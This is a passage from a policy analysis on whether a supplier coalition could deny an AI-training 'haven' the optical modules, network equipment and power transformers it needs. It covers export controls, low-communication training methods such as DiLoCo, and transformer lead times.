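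The immediate effect is visible in the accounts of AXT, a Californian company that makes its substrates in China. AXT received its first export permits in late June 2025, more than four months after the controls began. Its indium phosphide revenue rose from $3.6 million in the second quarter of that year to $13.1 million in the third, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*.

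Export permits remained slow, and in May 2026 AXT called them its most significant challenge. Delays to its shipments had disrupted two Taiwanese companies, VPEC and LandMark. Chen and Mo report that the average price of a six-inch wafer had risen 250% since the controls began, to $5,000. Coherent's chief executive joined President Trump's delegation to Beijing in May, partly to raise the issue. China began approving another batch of exports late that month, but Han (2026), in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*, found that the relief was limited. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the talks helped.

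By the autumn, the controls no longer explained most of the shortage. China had eased some of them, but Liu (2026), in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, still described a severe lack of substrates. In November, Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reported that AXT was also rationing supplies to its customers inside China, even though they need no export license. Demand had outgrown production everywhere, and the license requirement gave Chinese laser companies an advantage in getting the limited supply.

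China's hold on substrates is also weaker than its hold on indium. AXT and Japan's Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide substrates, and JX Advanced Metals, also Japanese, makes about 10%. 半导体产业纵横 puts AXT's Chinese subsidiary at about 36%, which leaves Sumitomo with roughly 43%, so the two Japanese companies make about half of the world's supply. Sumitomo told Reuters the controls had not affected its production. But a source in China's photonics industry said Sumitomo uses much of its output itself, and a new factory usually takes two to three years to start production.

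American companies reacted to the controls partly by looking for other sources. Coherent is expanding its own wafer capacity in Texas, for example. But they also committed themselves more deeply to China:

- In July 2026 Lumentum reserved capacity at AXT until the end of 2031 and agreed to pay two deposits of $43.5 million, as Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum* reports.
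- AXT's Chinese subsidiary arranged to raise up to $545 million, largely to expand production, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei*.
- In November Coherent agreed to buy substrates for its European factories from a Chinese supplier in a three-year deal described in Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal* (2026).

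American factories soon made up for the masks that China withheld in 2020. But demand for indium phosphide rose so quickly that companies needed every supplier, including the Chinese one, whose government had just restricted exports. China may therefore keep this lever for several years.

It is a lever over countries that make lasers, though, and hardly one over a haven. Suppose that each of the example site's 262,144 modules contains eight lasers, that a laser takes up half a square millimeter of wafer, and that half of the lasers work. A six-inch wafer has an area of about 17,700 square millimeters, so it yields about 17,700 working lasers. The site then needs

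262,144 × 8 ÷ 17,700 ≈ 118 wafers,

which would cost about $600,000 at the price Chen and Mo report. A shortage that worries Coherent and Lumentum would not keep a laser company from setting aside a hundred wafers for a customer willing to pay. China could, however, slow its export permits to punish the coalition's members for other measures against a haven. TrendForce warns of such a response if the United States restricts Chinese modules.

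### The Pentagon's proposed listing

In October 2025 Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended adding Innolight and Eoptolink to the Pentagon's 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes the list as a first step toward banning the government, and sometimes the general public, from buying a company's products. In May 2026 the foundation still described the listing as a recommendation.

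The proposal had no visible effect on sales. Innolight's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to 19.5 billion yuan, and Caixin Global reports that orders already filled its production schedule for the rest of 2026. Private cloud companies could lawfully keep buying, and a threat to a supplier's reputation does little when most of its customers, as here, have nowhere else to get so many modules.

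### The import ban and the FCC's component rule

In early August 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. The stated aim was to stop Chinese companies from stealing data or planting malicious software. Innolight's shares fell at least 13%. On the same day, China announced countermeasures against several American restrictions and barred an American testing company from doing business in China because it had worked with the FCC.

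In September the FCC published a final rule that did not contain the ban. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) reported relief in the data center industry, and *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) drew a similar conclusion. But the omission is less reassuring because the FCC had adopted the rule on July 22, about two weeks before the report of a ban. A ban on Chinese transceivers would most likely come through a separate decision.

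That decision would involve the Covered List, a register of equipment that Congress or US security agencies have judged an unacceptable risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the FCC authorization they need for sale in the United States. The FCC maintains the list but can't add to it on its own.

Until 2026, most kinds of parts from a listed company such as Huawei did not prevent a device from getting FCC authorization. The FCC's rule *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) largely ends this. Under the rule, the FCC refuses to authorize a new device that contains a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a listed company if it would refuse the same device made entirely by that company. For example, if the FCC would refuse a new Huawei switch, it would also refuse another company's new switch with a built-in Huawei transceiver.

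The definition of such a component is broad, covering any physical part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. Each lane of an 800G module runs more than five million times as fast. *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site 观察者网, concludes that modern high-speed modules probably meet the definition because they contain DSPs and control chips. It also points out that the FCC never declared all transceivers to be restricted components. The order mentions them mainly when summarizing outside comments.

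For now the rule doesn't affect Innolight or Eoptolink, because neither is on the Covered List. But the FCC left several ways to extend it:

- The FCC declined "at this time" to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's control. It cited a lack of supporting evidence and kept the question open.
- It proposed a ban on all components from listed companies, whether or not they contain digital logic.
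- It asked whether manufacturers should have to disclose who made certain parts and where, and named optical transceivers as a possible category.

Devices that are already authorized can stay on sale, so a ban on new models would take effect gradually as customers moved to faster devices.

The wording of any future listing would determine whether making modules in Southeast Asia avoids a ban. If the list named Innolight, 观察者网 expects the ban to cover modules from its foreign subsidiaries too. A ban on modules "produced in China" might not cover those made elsewhere, but moving only final assembly to Thailand might not be enough to avoid it, because the FCC also considers who designed a product and who controls its firmware. A ban on all foreign-made modules would cover those from Thailand and Malaysia. The FCC took this approach with routers in March 2026 and then exempted approved models,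 and the reported plan for transceivers was similar.

The disclosure proposal is the more useful part of the proceeding for a supplier coalition. A US import ban wouldn't stop a haven from buying Chinese modules, and it could even help the haven, because Innolight would have to find new customers for whatever it could no longer sell in the United States. A record of who made each transceiver could help investigators trace diverted equipment back to its first buyer. The FCC's proposal would create such records only for products that need FCC authorization, so the coalition's other members would have to require the same disclosure.

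### Could a coalition deny modules, or only the chips inside them?

A coalition without China cannot keep a haven from getting optical modules. Even if every American, Japanese and European manufacturer refused to sell, the haven could still buy from Chinese companies, which make most of the world's supply.

The United States and Taiwan could stop most of the supply of digital signal processors (DSPs) for optical transceivers. An 800G module typically contains one, designed by Broadcom or Marvell and made by TSMC in Taiwan. But cutting off Innolight entirely would also cut off the American data centers that buy its modules. A better option would be to let Innolight keep buying DSPs on the condition that it sells no modules to the haven. Innolight would have strong reasons to agree, since it relies on American chips and earns most of its revenue from American customers.

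That condition would be hard to enforce. Modules follow common standards, so one that Innolight sold to a cloud company in Singapore may work in the haven's switches. The example site's 262,000 modules weigh roughly 100 grams each, or about 26 tonnes in total, which a single cargo plane can carry. Each module stores its serial number electronically, but investigators would need someone inside the haven to read it.

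The haven could also avoid the DSP chip. "Linear" modules leave it out and rely on the switch chip to clean up the signal. They use less power but tolerate less distortion, and they work only with switches that can do the extra processing. Many older 100 Gb/s modules don't need such a DSP because their light pulses have only two brightness levels. Links at that speed would barely slow the training of some large models, though they would slow mixture-of-experts models more.

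Huawei's experience gives another reason for doubt, because US restrictions have not kept the company from equipping a large optical network. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, yet each CloudMatrix 384 contains thousands of 400 Gb/s modules. Those modules may use Chinese DSPs, diverted American ones or none at all.

China has more power over the supply of transceivers than any other country, but how much depends on whether other manufacturing countries also refuse to sell. If Beijing alone refused, the haven could buy from Coherent or another manufacturer outside China, probably at a high price and after a wait. If the other countries were already refusing, China would be the only large source of new modules and could supply the haven or cut it off by itself. China would still need foreign DSPs to supply the fastest types, but it could supply many slower ones without them.

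A coalition that included China could withhold most new high-speed modules with little lost revenue, since other customers would buy them. It would have to act before delivery, because the haven could stockpile spares. If 1% of the example site's modules failed each year, the haven would need about 2,600 replacements annually, and several years' worth would fit in one room. Used modules would also remain available, since cloud companies have installed tens of millions and will discard many working ones as they move to faster networks.

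### Would co-packaged optics change who is in control?

Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC could gain much more control over optical links if co-packaged optics (CPO) replaces separate transceiver modules. In CPO, the manufacturer puts the optical engine, which converts between electrical and optical signals, in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal travels a very short distance instead of crossing a circuit board, so it degrades less and needs less processing. Nvidia says its design is five times as energy-efficient as conventional modules and lets applications run five times as long without interruption, although these are a seller's figures.

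The companies that can build electronic and optical chips together have the most power over CPO. TSMC leads with its COUPE platform, which stacks an electronic chip on an optical one, and works closely with Nvidia and Broadcom. 半导体产业纵横 considers Chinese factories clearly behind in manufacturing silicon photonics for other companies. A haven that wanted a CPO switch would have to buy the switch and its optics together, mostly from companies under American or Taiwanese jurisdiction. If Nvidia refused to sell, the haven could no longer get the optics from Innolight.

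China would keep some influence even then. CPO still needs indium phosphide lasers, which Nvidia places in separate units so that operators can replace them when they fail. The haven would need spare lasers as long as it ran the switches. Nvidia also publicly lists TFC, the Chinese parts company with the joint venture in Singapore, as a CPO partner.

The move to CPO has begun, but an older design may slow it down. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that its CPO switches for Ethernet had entered volume production and that it had delivered some to major customers. Several cloud companies favor near-packaged optics (NPO), which puts the optical engine on the circuit board close to the chip but not in the same package, so the operator can choose the engine's supplier separately. In April Google ordered 12 million NPO modules for several generations of its AI systems, according to 半导体产业纵横. Innolight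 won 60% of the order and Eoptolink 40%, so NPO leaves the Chinese companies' position largely intact.

Ordinary modules will probably remain common for the rest of the decade, because manufacturers are still expanding production and most existing switches can't use anything else. 半导体产业纵横 and Caixin Global treat CPO as a longer-term threat to Chinese module companies.

Even a fast transition to CPO might not help a coalition much. A haven only needs a network good enough for the training it wants to do, even if more efficient ones exist. If the leading cloud companies moved to CPO, they would need fewer ordinary modules and would sell off more used ones, so a haven could get the older technology more easily.

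## Can low-communication training get around a network embargo?

A haven that can't buy enough switches and transceivers could use low-communication training, which needs fewer of them. Accelerators work in separate groups that exchange updates rarely instead of at every step. This cuts the traffic between groups by a factor of a hundred or more, so ordinary internet connections can carry it. The accelerators within each group still need fast links, and using many groups can make the finished model somewhat worse.

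### How DiLoCo works

Most of these methods descend from DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It is a form of data parallelism, so every group holds a full copy of the model. One round goes as follows:

1. Every group starts with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each group trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps, usually between 30 and 500. It uses an ordinary optimizer, the rule that turns calculated corrections into new weights.
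3. Each group m subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives θ_old − θ_m.
4. The M groups average these differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ).
6. Every group replaces its weights with θ_new and starts the next round.

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ, which sets each weight to the average of the groups' values. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that this performed poorly. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. A standard way of writing it, with their settings, is

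v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ;

θ_new = θ_old − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new).

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two groups end the first round with 0.90 and 0.96. The average difference is 0.07, so plain averaging would give 0.93. With momentum, v starts at zero and becomes 0.07, and the new weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.063) ≈ 0.907. The outer optimizer has moved the weight further in the direction the groups agreed on. If the groups had moved it in opposite directions, the differences would mostly have canceled out.

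### How much traffic it saves

Take eight groups that train a model with 100 billion weights, store each value in 16 bits (two bytes) and need 10 seconds for a step. The full list of corrections is 200 GB long. In a ring all-reduce, each group sends

2 × (8 − 1)/8 × 200 GB = 350 GB.

If the groups did this at every step, each would have to send 35 GB per second, or 280 Gb/s. With one exchange every 500 steps, the average falls to

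280 Gb/s ÷ 500 = 0.56 Gb/s,

which is less than many home fiber connections can carry.

The groups send data in bursts, however, not at a steady average rate. In the original method, they stop training while they exchange updates. Sending 350 GB over a 10 Gb/s line takes 280 seconds. Since the groups train for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, they would spend about 5% of their time waiting. A haven could accept that loss, and later versions of the method avoid most of it.

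### What the early experiments found

The first tests were small. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained models of 60 to 400 million weights on web text, mostly with eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their main model, with 150 million weights, reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computing and data in the same time.

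Conventional training that made eight times as many, smaller updates did better than both, reaching a perplexity of 14.72 with the same computing, but it took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore gained speed by using its data less efficiently, as Douillard and colleagues acknowledge. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9%.

It was unclear whether this would hold for larger models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of up to 2.4 billion weights with different numbers of groups, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. They compared the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, with that of conventional training on the same number of tokens:

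| Weights | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the size of the model. From these results, Charles and colleagues predicted that training with two groups would beat conventional training above a few billion weights, and they confirmed this with models of 4 and 10 billion. The trend with model size favors a haven, which would want to train a large model.

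*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the bursts by having the groups exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send each value in 4 bits. With two groups and a model of 1 billion weights, the method exchanged 11 terabytes (TB) over the whole run, while conventional training exchanged 4,418 TB and reached the same loss. Over a 1 Gb/s line, the run would have taken about 9 hours instead of 1,097.

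In the paper's simulation of a model with 100 billion weights, conventional training needed about 300 Gb/s between groups to keep the accelerators busy 95% of the time, close to the 280 Gb/s in the worked case. The new method needed between 1 and 5 Gb/s. This is more than its long-run average, because a part that arrives late still holds up the group.

### The largest runs of 2026

The leading public example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers and paid contributors trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as the largest of its kind by both compute and model size. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, typically with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators each, and they could join or leave at will.

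The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, far more often than in the original DiLoCo tests, but compressed them heavily. From each block of 4,096 values, a group sent only the 64 largest, with two bits for the size of each and 12 for its position. It saved the remainder and added it to the next update, so little information was permanently lost. Compression reduced each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Each round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

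The table compares this run with two others. The estimates of total computing use the usual six operations per weight and token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Hardware | Operations | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 B200s in up to 20 groups | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
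| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s holding 3 copies | 7 × 10²⁰ | 82% |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit updates every 100 steps. Its groups trained for about 38 minutes, then waited more than 8 minutes for each exchange, even though the model was a seventh the size of Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B is competent but performs like an older model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023 after training it in a data center on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B can't isolate the effect of slow links, because the two models were also trained on different data with different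 recipes.

The training run's size matters more to a supplier coalition than the model's test scores. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, almost half the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose, on about 160 accelerators with no shared high-speed network.

Google has tested the approach under more controlled conditions. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that training in eight groups matched conventional training on standard tests for models of up to 9 billion weights, with comparable results for two mixture-of-experts models. They also trained a 12-billion-weight model across several parts of the United States. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that this run used connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s between data centers and was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distance. Douillard,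 Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning conventional training across several sites would have reserved more bandwidth.

### Why these runs are so far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the largest internet-based training runs used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, then still in training, falls within the range Epoch AI gave for such runs. The computing used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that this would happen this decade.

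The reason behind that forecast does not apply to a haven the size of the example site, which would already have the accelerators that volunteer projects lack. Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be manageable but thinks that decentralized projects will fail to gather enough accelerators. The largest active network it found performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The example site, under one owner, would perform about twenty times as many.

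Epoch AI's earlier article *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* also rejects the conventional view that large training runs need a single contiguous site. It considers big companies with several data centers in different grid regions, whose situation is closer to a haven's than that of a volunteer network.

There is less evidence that this works for frontier-scale models. Google's published tests stop at 12 billion weights, and the only larger completed run in the table is Covenant-72B. 0G, which sells decentralized AI services, says its training framework can handle 107 billion weights, but it does not present this as a finished model. A haven training a trillion-weight model this way would be going well beyond what anyone has shown in public.

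### Each group still needs memory and fast links

Every group of accelerators in a DiLoCo run has to hold the whole model. Training with a common optimizer takes about 12 bytes per weight, for the weight itself and two running averages, so a model with a trillion weights needs 12 TB. A group would need at least 63 accelerators with 192 GB of HBM each to hold that, and in practice more, because the calculations also use memory.

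DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds data equal in size to two more copies of the model, which raises the total data stored by two-thirds. But a group rarely uses this extra data, so it can keep most of it in ordinary server memory. Douillard and colleagues calculate that the streaming version needs only about 2% more HBM for a 100-billion-weight model.

The accelerators in a group share one copy of the model, so they have to exchange partial results constantly. DiLoCo does not reduce this traffic. A haven that uses it can do without a fast network between groups, but still needs a scale-up network, or a very good scale-out network, within each group.

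Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes how the company Macrocosmos tried to remove this requirement too. Macrocosmos divided the model's layers among 16 accelerators in different places, so that no participant had to hold the whole model. The accelerators compressed the data they passed from layer to layer by a factor of 64. The system trained about 65% as fast as the same equipment would have in one data center.

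Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, having used about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The run is good evidence that such a system can operate at this size, but almost no evidence about the quality of the model it would produce. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, the 48 accelerators would need nearly four years to process 1.1 trillion tokens. Pluralis, another company working on the problem, reports training a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world.

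### More groups can mean a worse model

Epoch AI calculates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one group to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting training by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating this naively, Epoch AI finds that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a conventional run to produce an equally good model.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a haven that trains a large model with few groups. The penalty in the scaling experiments shrank as models grew, and Google's 2026 tests showed essentially none with eight groups. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues got slightly worse results with 16 groups and a model of 2 billion weights. They suggest that larger models and more text would offset the loss. None of these studies trained a large model with hundreds of groups, so the estimate for that case is little more than a guess.

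Compression has limits too. In the same Google experiments, sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 did almost no harm, while sending 2 bits raised the loss by 32%. Covenant-72B worked with 2 bits because each group saved what it had left out and sent it later.

### Slow and broken groups

In basic DiLoCo, all groups wait for the slowest one before they continue. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper on a variant that relaxes this requirement, describes the exchange between groups in basic DiLoCo as still bandwidth-heavy and fragile when workers are slow or temporarily fail.

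The method tolerates missing updates better than waiting for them. In the 2023 tests, Douillard and colleagues made each group miss half of its exchanges at random, and perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Google's newer version therefore uses a central program that collects updates from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for the others, and then continues without them. The program gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more text.

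In a test with two generations of Google accelerators, the equipment did useful work only 84% of the time when the system waited for all of them. Not waiting at all raised this to 100% but made the model much worse, especially at interpreting images. With the grace period, the equipment stayed fully busy and the model was about as good as when the system waited for all the accelerators.

An embargoed haven might end up with mixed hardware if it buys accelerators in small lots from several brokers. With low-communication training, it could put each type in its own group and still use all of them to train one model. In a conventional cluster, the fastest accelerators would be idle for part of each step while the slowest finished.

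### Running models and reinforcement learning

A network embargo does even less to stop a haven from running finished models. Each copy of the model answers its own users and has no need to communicate with other copies. Questions and answers are only text. If all the accelerators at the example site matched the 1,943 tokens per second from Huawei's CloudMatrix test, and each token took four bytes, their combined output would be

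65,536 × 1,943 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.5 GB per second, or about 4 Gb/s.

One port on an old switch could carry that. The accelerators that share a copy do need fast links, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

Much of today's training resembles running a model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. According to Epoch AI, generating the answers takes more accelerator time than adjusting the weights, because generation is limited by memory speed. This sampling can take place almost anywhere. The accelerators doing it send back text and scores, and occasionally receive new weights.

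The sampling groups don't need the new weights immediately. Developers often let them work with a version two to five steps old, so that the transfer can happen in the background. Sending a trillion weights at one byte each over a 10 Gb/s line would take about 13 minutes. INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized run of this type that Epoch AI found, used more than 800 nodes to train a 32-billion-weight model. Its machines that wrote answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

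The developer of INTELLECT-2 trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. This is simpler and more efficient, but a haven under embargo may be unable to get a central cluster.

### What a network embargo could still deny

The example site shows how much equipment a haven could save. The table assumes 64-port switches and full bandwidth inside each group, and counts only the transceivers on links between switches. The figures in the last column extend Epoch AI's estimate of the quality penalty and are probably too high for a large model.

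| Arrangement | Switches | Transceivers | Computing needed for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 5,120 | 262,144 | 1 |
| 8 groups of 8,192 | about 5,120 | about 262,000 | 1.5 times |
| 32 groups of 2,048 | about 3,070 | about 131,000 | 2 times |
| 910 racks of 72 | about 45 | about 1,900 | 3.8 times |

Splitting the cluster into eight groups of 8,192 accelerators saves almost no networking equipment, because each group still needs three tiers of switches. The first real saving comes with 32 groups of 2,048, which need only two tiers each. In principle, a single old switch with 32 ports at 400 Gb/s could join all 32 groups. For a trillion-weight model, each group would send about 3.9 TB every 79 minutes, and each exchange would take 78 seconds.

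With one group per rack, the site would need almost no scale-out network. But the model would barely fit in a rack, and nobody has tried anything close to 910 groups with a model this large. Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, with 384 accelerators each, would have more room for the model, but their scale-up networks contain so many optical links that the site would still need about 1.2 million transceivers.

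The scale-up network is therefore the most important part of the network, but Nvidia and Huawei sell it with their accelerators. Withholding it would matter more if the haven bought loose accelerators or gaming cards and had to connect them itself. Switches and transceivers for use within a group keep some value as levers, but the haven needs fewer of them and can use older ones. InfiniBand, the newest port speeds and the top tier of a large network lose most of their value as levers.

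A quality penalty would not keep the haven below a strict limit either. Even if low-communication training needed 3.8 times the computing, the example site could match a conventional run of 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half days, compared with about fifteen hours without the penalty. For a haven that wanted to compete with frontier models, the same penalty would be like losing almost three-quarters of its accelerators, so it would probably prefer a conventional cluster with old switches.

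Low-communication training also lets the haven split the site. Thirteen data centers of just under 10 MW each could share the work over fiber leased from telephone companies, at an average of about 6 Gb/s per site for a trillion-weight model. Satellites might miss sites that small. Epoch AI makes the related point that regulation in general often relies on training taking place in large data centers. Smaller sites would also need much smaller power transformers than a single 125 MW site.

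## Why are large transformers scarce, and who could refuse to sell them?

A haven needs transformers whether it builds one data center or thirteen, because electricity has to arrive at a high voltage and reach the servers at a low one. Buyers in the United States and Europe can wait years for a large transformer. Even so, a refusal to sell would probably not stop a haven, because companies in many countries can build transformers of the size the example site needs, and China makes more transformers than any other country.

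### What a transformer does

A transformer has two or more coils of wire, called windings, around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, and this changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second winding. The voltage of each winding is proportional to its number of turns, so a transformer with 7,000 turns in the first winding and 1,000 in the second lowers 230 kilovolts (kV) to about 33 kV.

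Grids use high voltages because a line can then carry the same power with less current, and the heat lost in the line rises with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss by a factor of a hundred.

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). The figure is usually a little higher than the load in megawatts, because voltage and current don't rise and fall exactly together. With a typical allowance for this, the example site needs

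125 MW ÷ 0.96 ≈ 130 MVA.

On a 230 kV line, that load draws about 330 amperes in each of the three wires. At 400 volts it would draw about 188,000 amperes, so the site keeps the voltage high until the power is close to the racks.

Three kinds of transformer stand between a power station and a server:

| Type | What it does | Usual size | Average US lead time, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
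| Generator step-up unit | raises a power station's output to the voltage of the transmission grid | tens to hundreds of MVA | 144 weeks |
| Substation power transformer | lowers the grid's voltage for a town or a large site | 10 to several hundred MVA | 128 weeks |
| Distribution transformer | lowers the voltage again near the point of use | up to a few MVA | about 30 weeks |

The lead times come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, as relayed by Cuthrell (2025), in *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*.

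We assume the example site has a substation with three 70 MVA transformers. Any two can carry 140 MVA, so the site keeps running if one fails. At least 52 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA each would feed the racks and cooling equipment. The haven would need step-up transformers only if it also built a power station.

### Why manufacturers build each unit to order

According to the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), the design of a power transformer depends on the layout of the grid, the expected load and the space available. Manufacturers therefore can't stockpile identical units and have to work closely with each buyer.

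A large transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel. Steelmakers roll and heat the steel so that its crystals line up, which lets it magnetize easily in one direction and waste less energy as heat. The transformer manufacturer cuts the steel into thin sheets, stacks them into a core and fits copper windings insulated with paper and pressboard. It then dries the assembly in an oven, because moisture weakens the insulation. Finally, it lowers the assembly into a steel tank and fills the tank with oil, which insulates and cools the transformer.

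Two other parts, bushings and tap changers, come largely from specialists. Bushings are insulated sleeves that carry the high-voltage conductors through the tank wall. A tap changer adjusts the number of winding turns in use to keep the output voltage steady when the grid's voltage drifts. Finally, the factory tests every unit at voltages well above its rating, including pulses that imitate lightning.

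A delay in any of these parts delays the whole unit. Bushings alone have lead times of two years, according to an interview with the head of Trench Group, which makes them (Patel, 2026, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*).

### Why factories fell behind

US demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation power transformers rose 116%. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes the rise in step-up demand to renewable energy, since each new solar or wind project needs a step-up transformer. Data centers and new factories added to the demand, and many older transformers are due for replacement.

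Manufacturers were slow to expand. Chopra and Boucher, in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, explain that a transformer factory can take decades to pay for itself, so companies with full order books and high margins have little reason to risk building another. Making transformers also requires skilled workers, particularly to wind the copper. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled, which suggests that much of the price increase came from scarcity rather than the cost of materials.

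Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) forecasts that new factories able to make nearly 200,000 MVA a year will open in 2026, with the United States adding the most capacity. Cuthrell cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that the US shortfall in power transformers will shrink from 30% in 2025 to 5% in 2030, and the shortfall in step-up transformers from 47% to 14%. An AI agreement meant to last for decades therefore can't depend on today's long waits for transformers.

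### How long buyers wait and what they pay

The most widely quoted lead times were published in 2026 but probably repeat a Wood Mackenzie survey from 2025. The Next Web's average of 128 weeks, published in July 2026, is identical to Wood Mackenzie's figure for the second quarter of 2025. The average of 2.5 years in Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), published in November, is about the same. Waits may have eased since the survey, because Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) shows that the average for power transformers had already fallen by 10 weeks in a single quarter.

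Estimates for other markets cover a wide range:

- The IEA surveyed leading companies around the world and found waits of up to four years for large power transformers. Average waits had nearly doubled since 2021.
- The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer manufacturer, spoke of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).
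- Power Peak Digest, citing Rystad, gives more than 24 months for units of 100 MVA or more in Europe and North America, and more than 12 months for units above 20 MVA. It adds that waits and prices had largely stopped rising.

Size explains part of the difference. In the industry, "large power transformer" often means a unit of 100 MVA or more. The example site's units are smaller, at 70 MVA, so the haven would probably wait one to two years for a European or American one.

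One broker, Patrick Tarver, denies that there is a shortage. He says in POWER's *Transformers in 2026* that he can deliver standard substation units of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He thinks utilities wait longer because their purchasing rules exclude unfamiliar manufacturers. Tarver profits if buyers believe him, and POWER calls the claim difficult to validate. But a haven in a hurry would have no such rules and would turn to brokers like him.

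Lead times are shorter in China than in the US. Liao's *Inside China's Transformer Export Boom* summarizes Chinese press reports that some companies in Changzhou deliver in a few months what takes up to 24 months abroad. These reports promote Chinese industry, and "a few months" probably doesn't apply to every large unit. People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026) says that some manufacturers' data center orders run through 2027. Many Western manufacturers have even longer queues.

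Prices matter less to a haven than waiting times. US prices for power transformers have risen 77% since 2019, according to POWER, and the IEA found a similar increase worldwide. Recent European contracts for units of 50 to 100 MVA cost $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, according to Power Peak Digest. At that price, the three units for the example site would cost

3 × 70 × $30,000 to $35,000 ≈ $6.3 to $7.4 million.

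At $20,000 each, the accelerators would cost $1.3 billion, roughly 200 times as much as the transformers. Paying triple the market price for the transformers would add only about 1% to the combined cost.

### Who makes power transformers

The industry has a few global companies and many national ones. The table lists some manufacturers that could supply a haven. The IEA and POWER name most of them.

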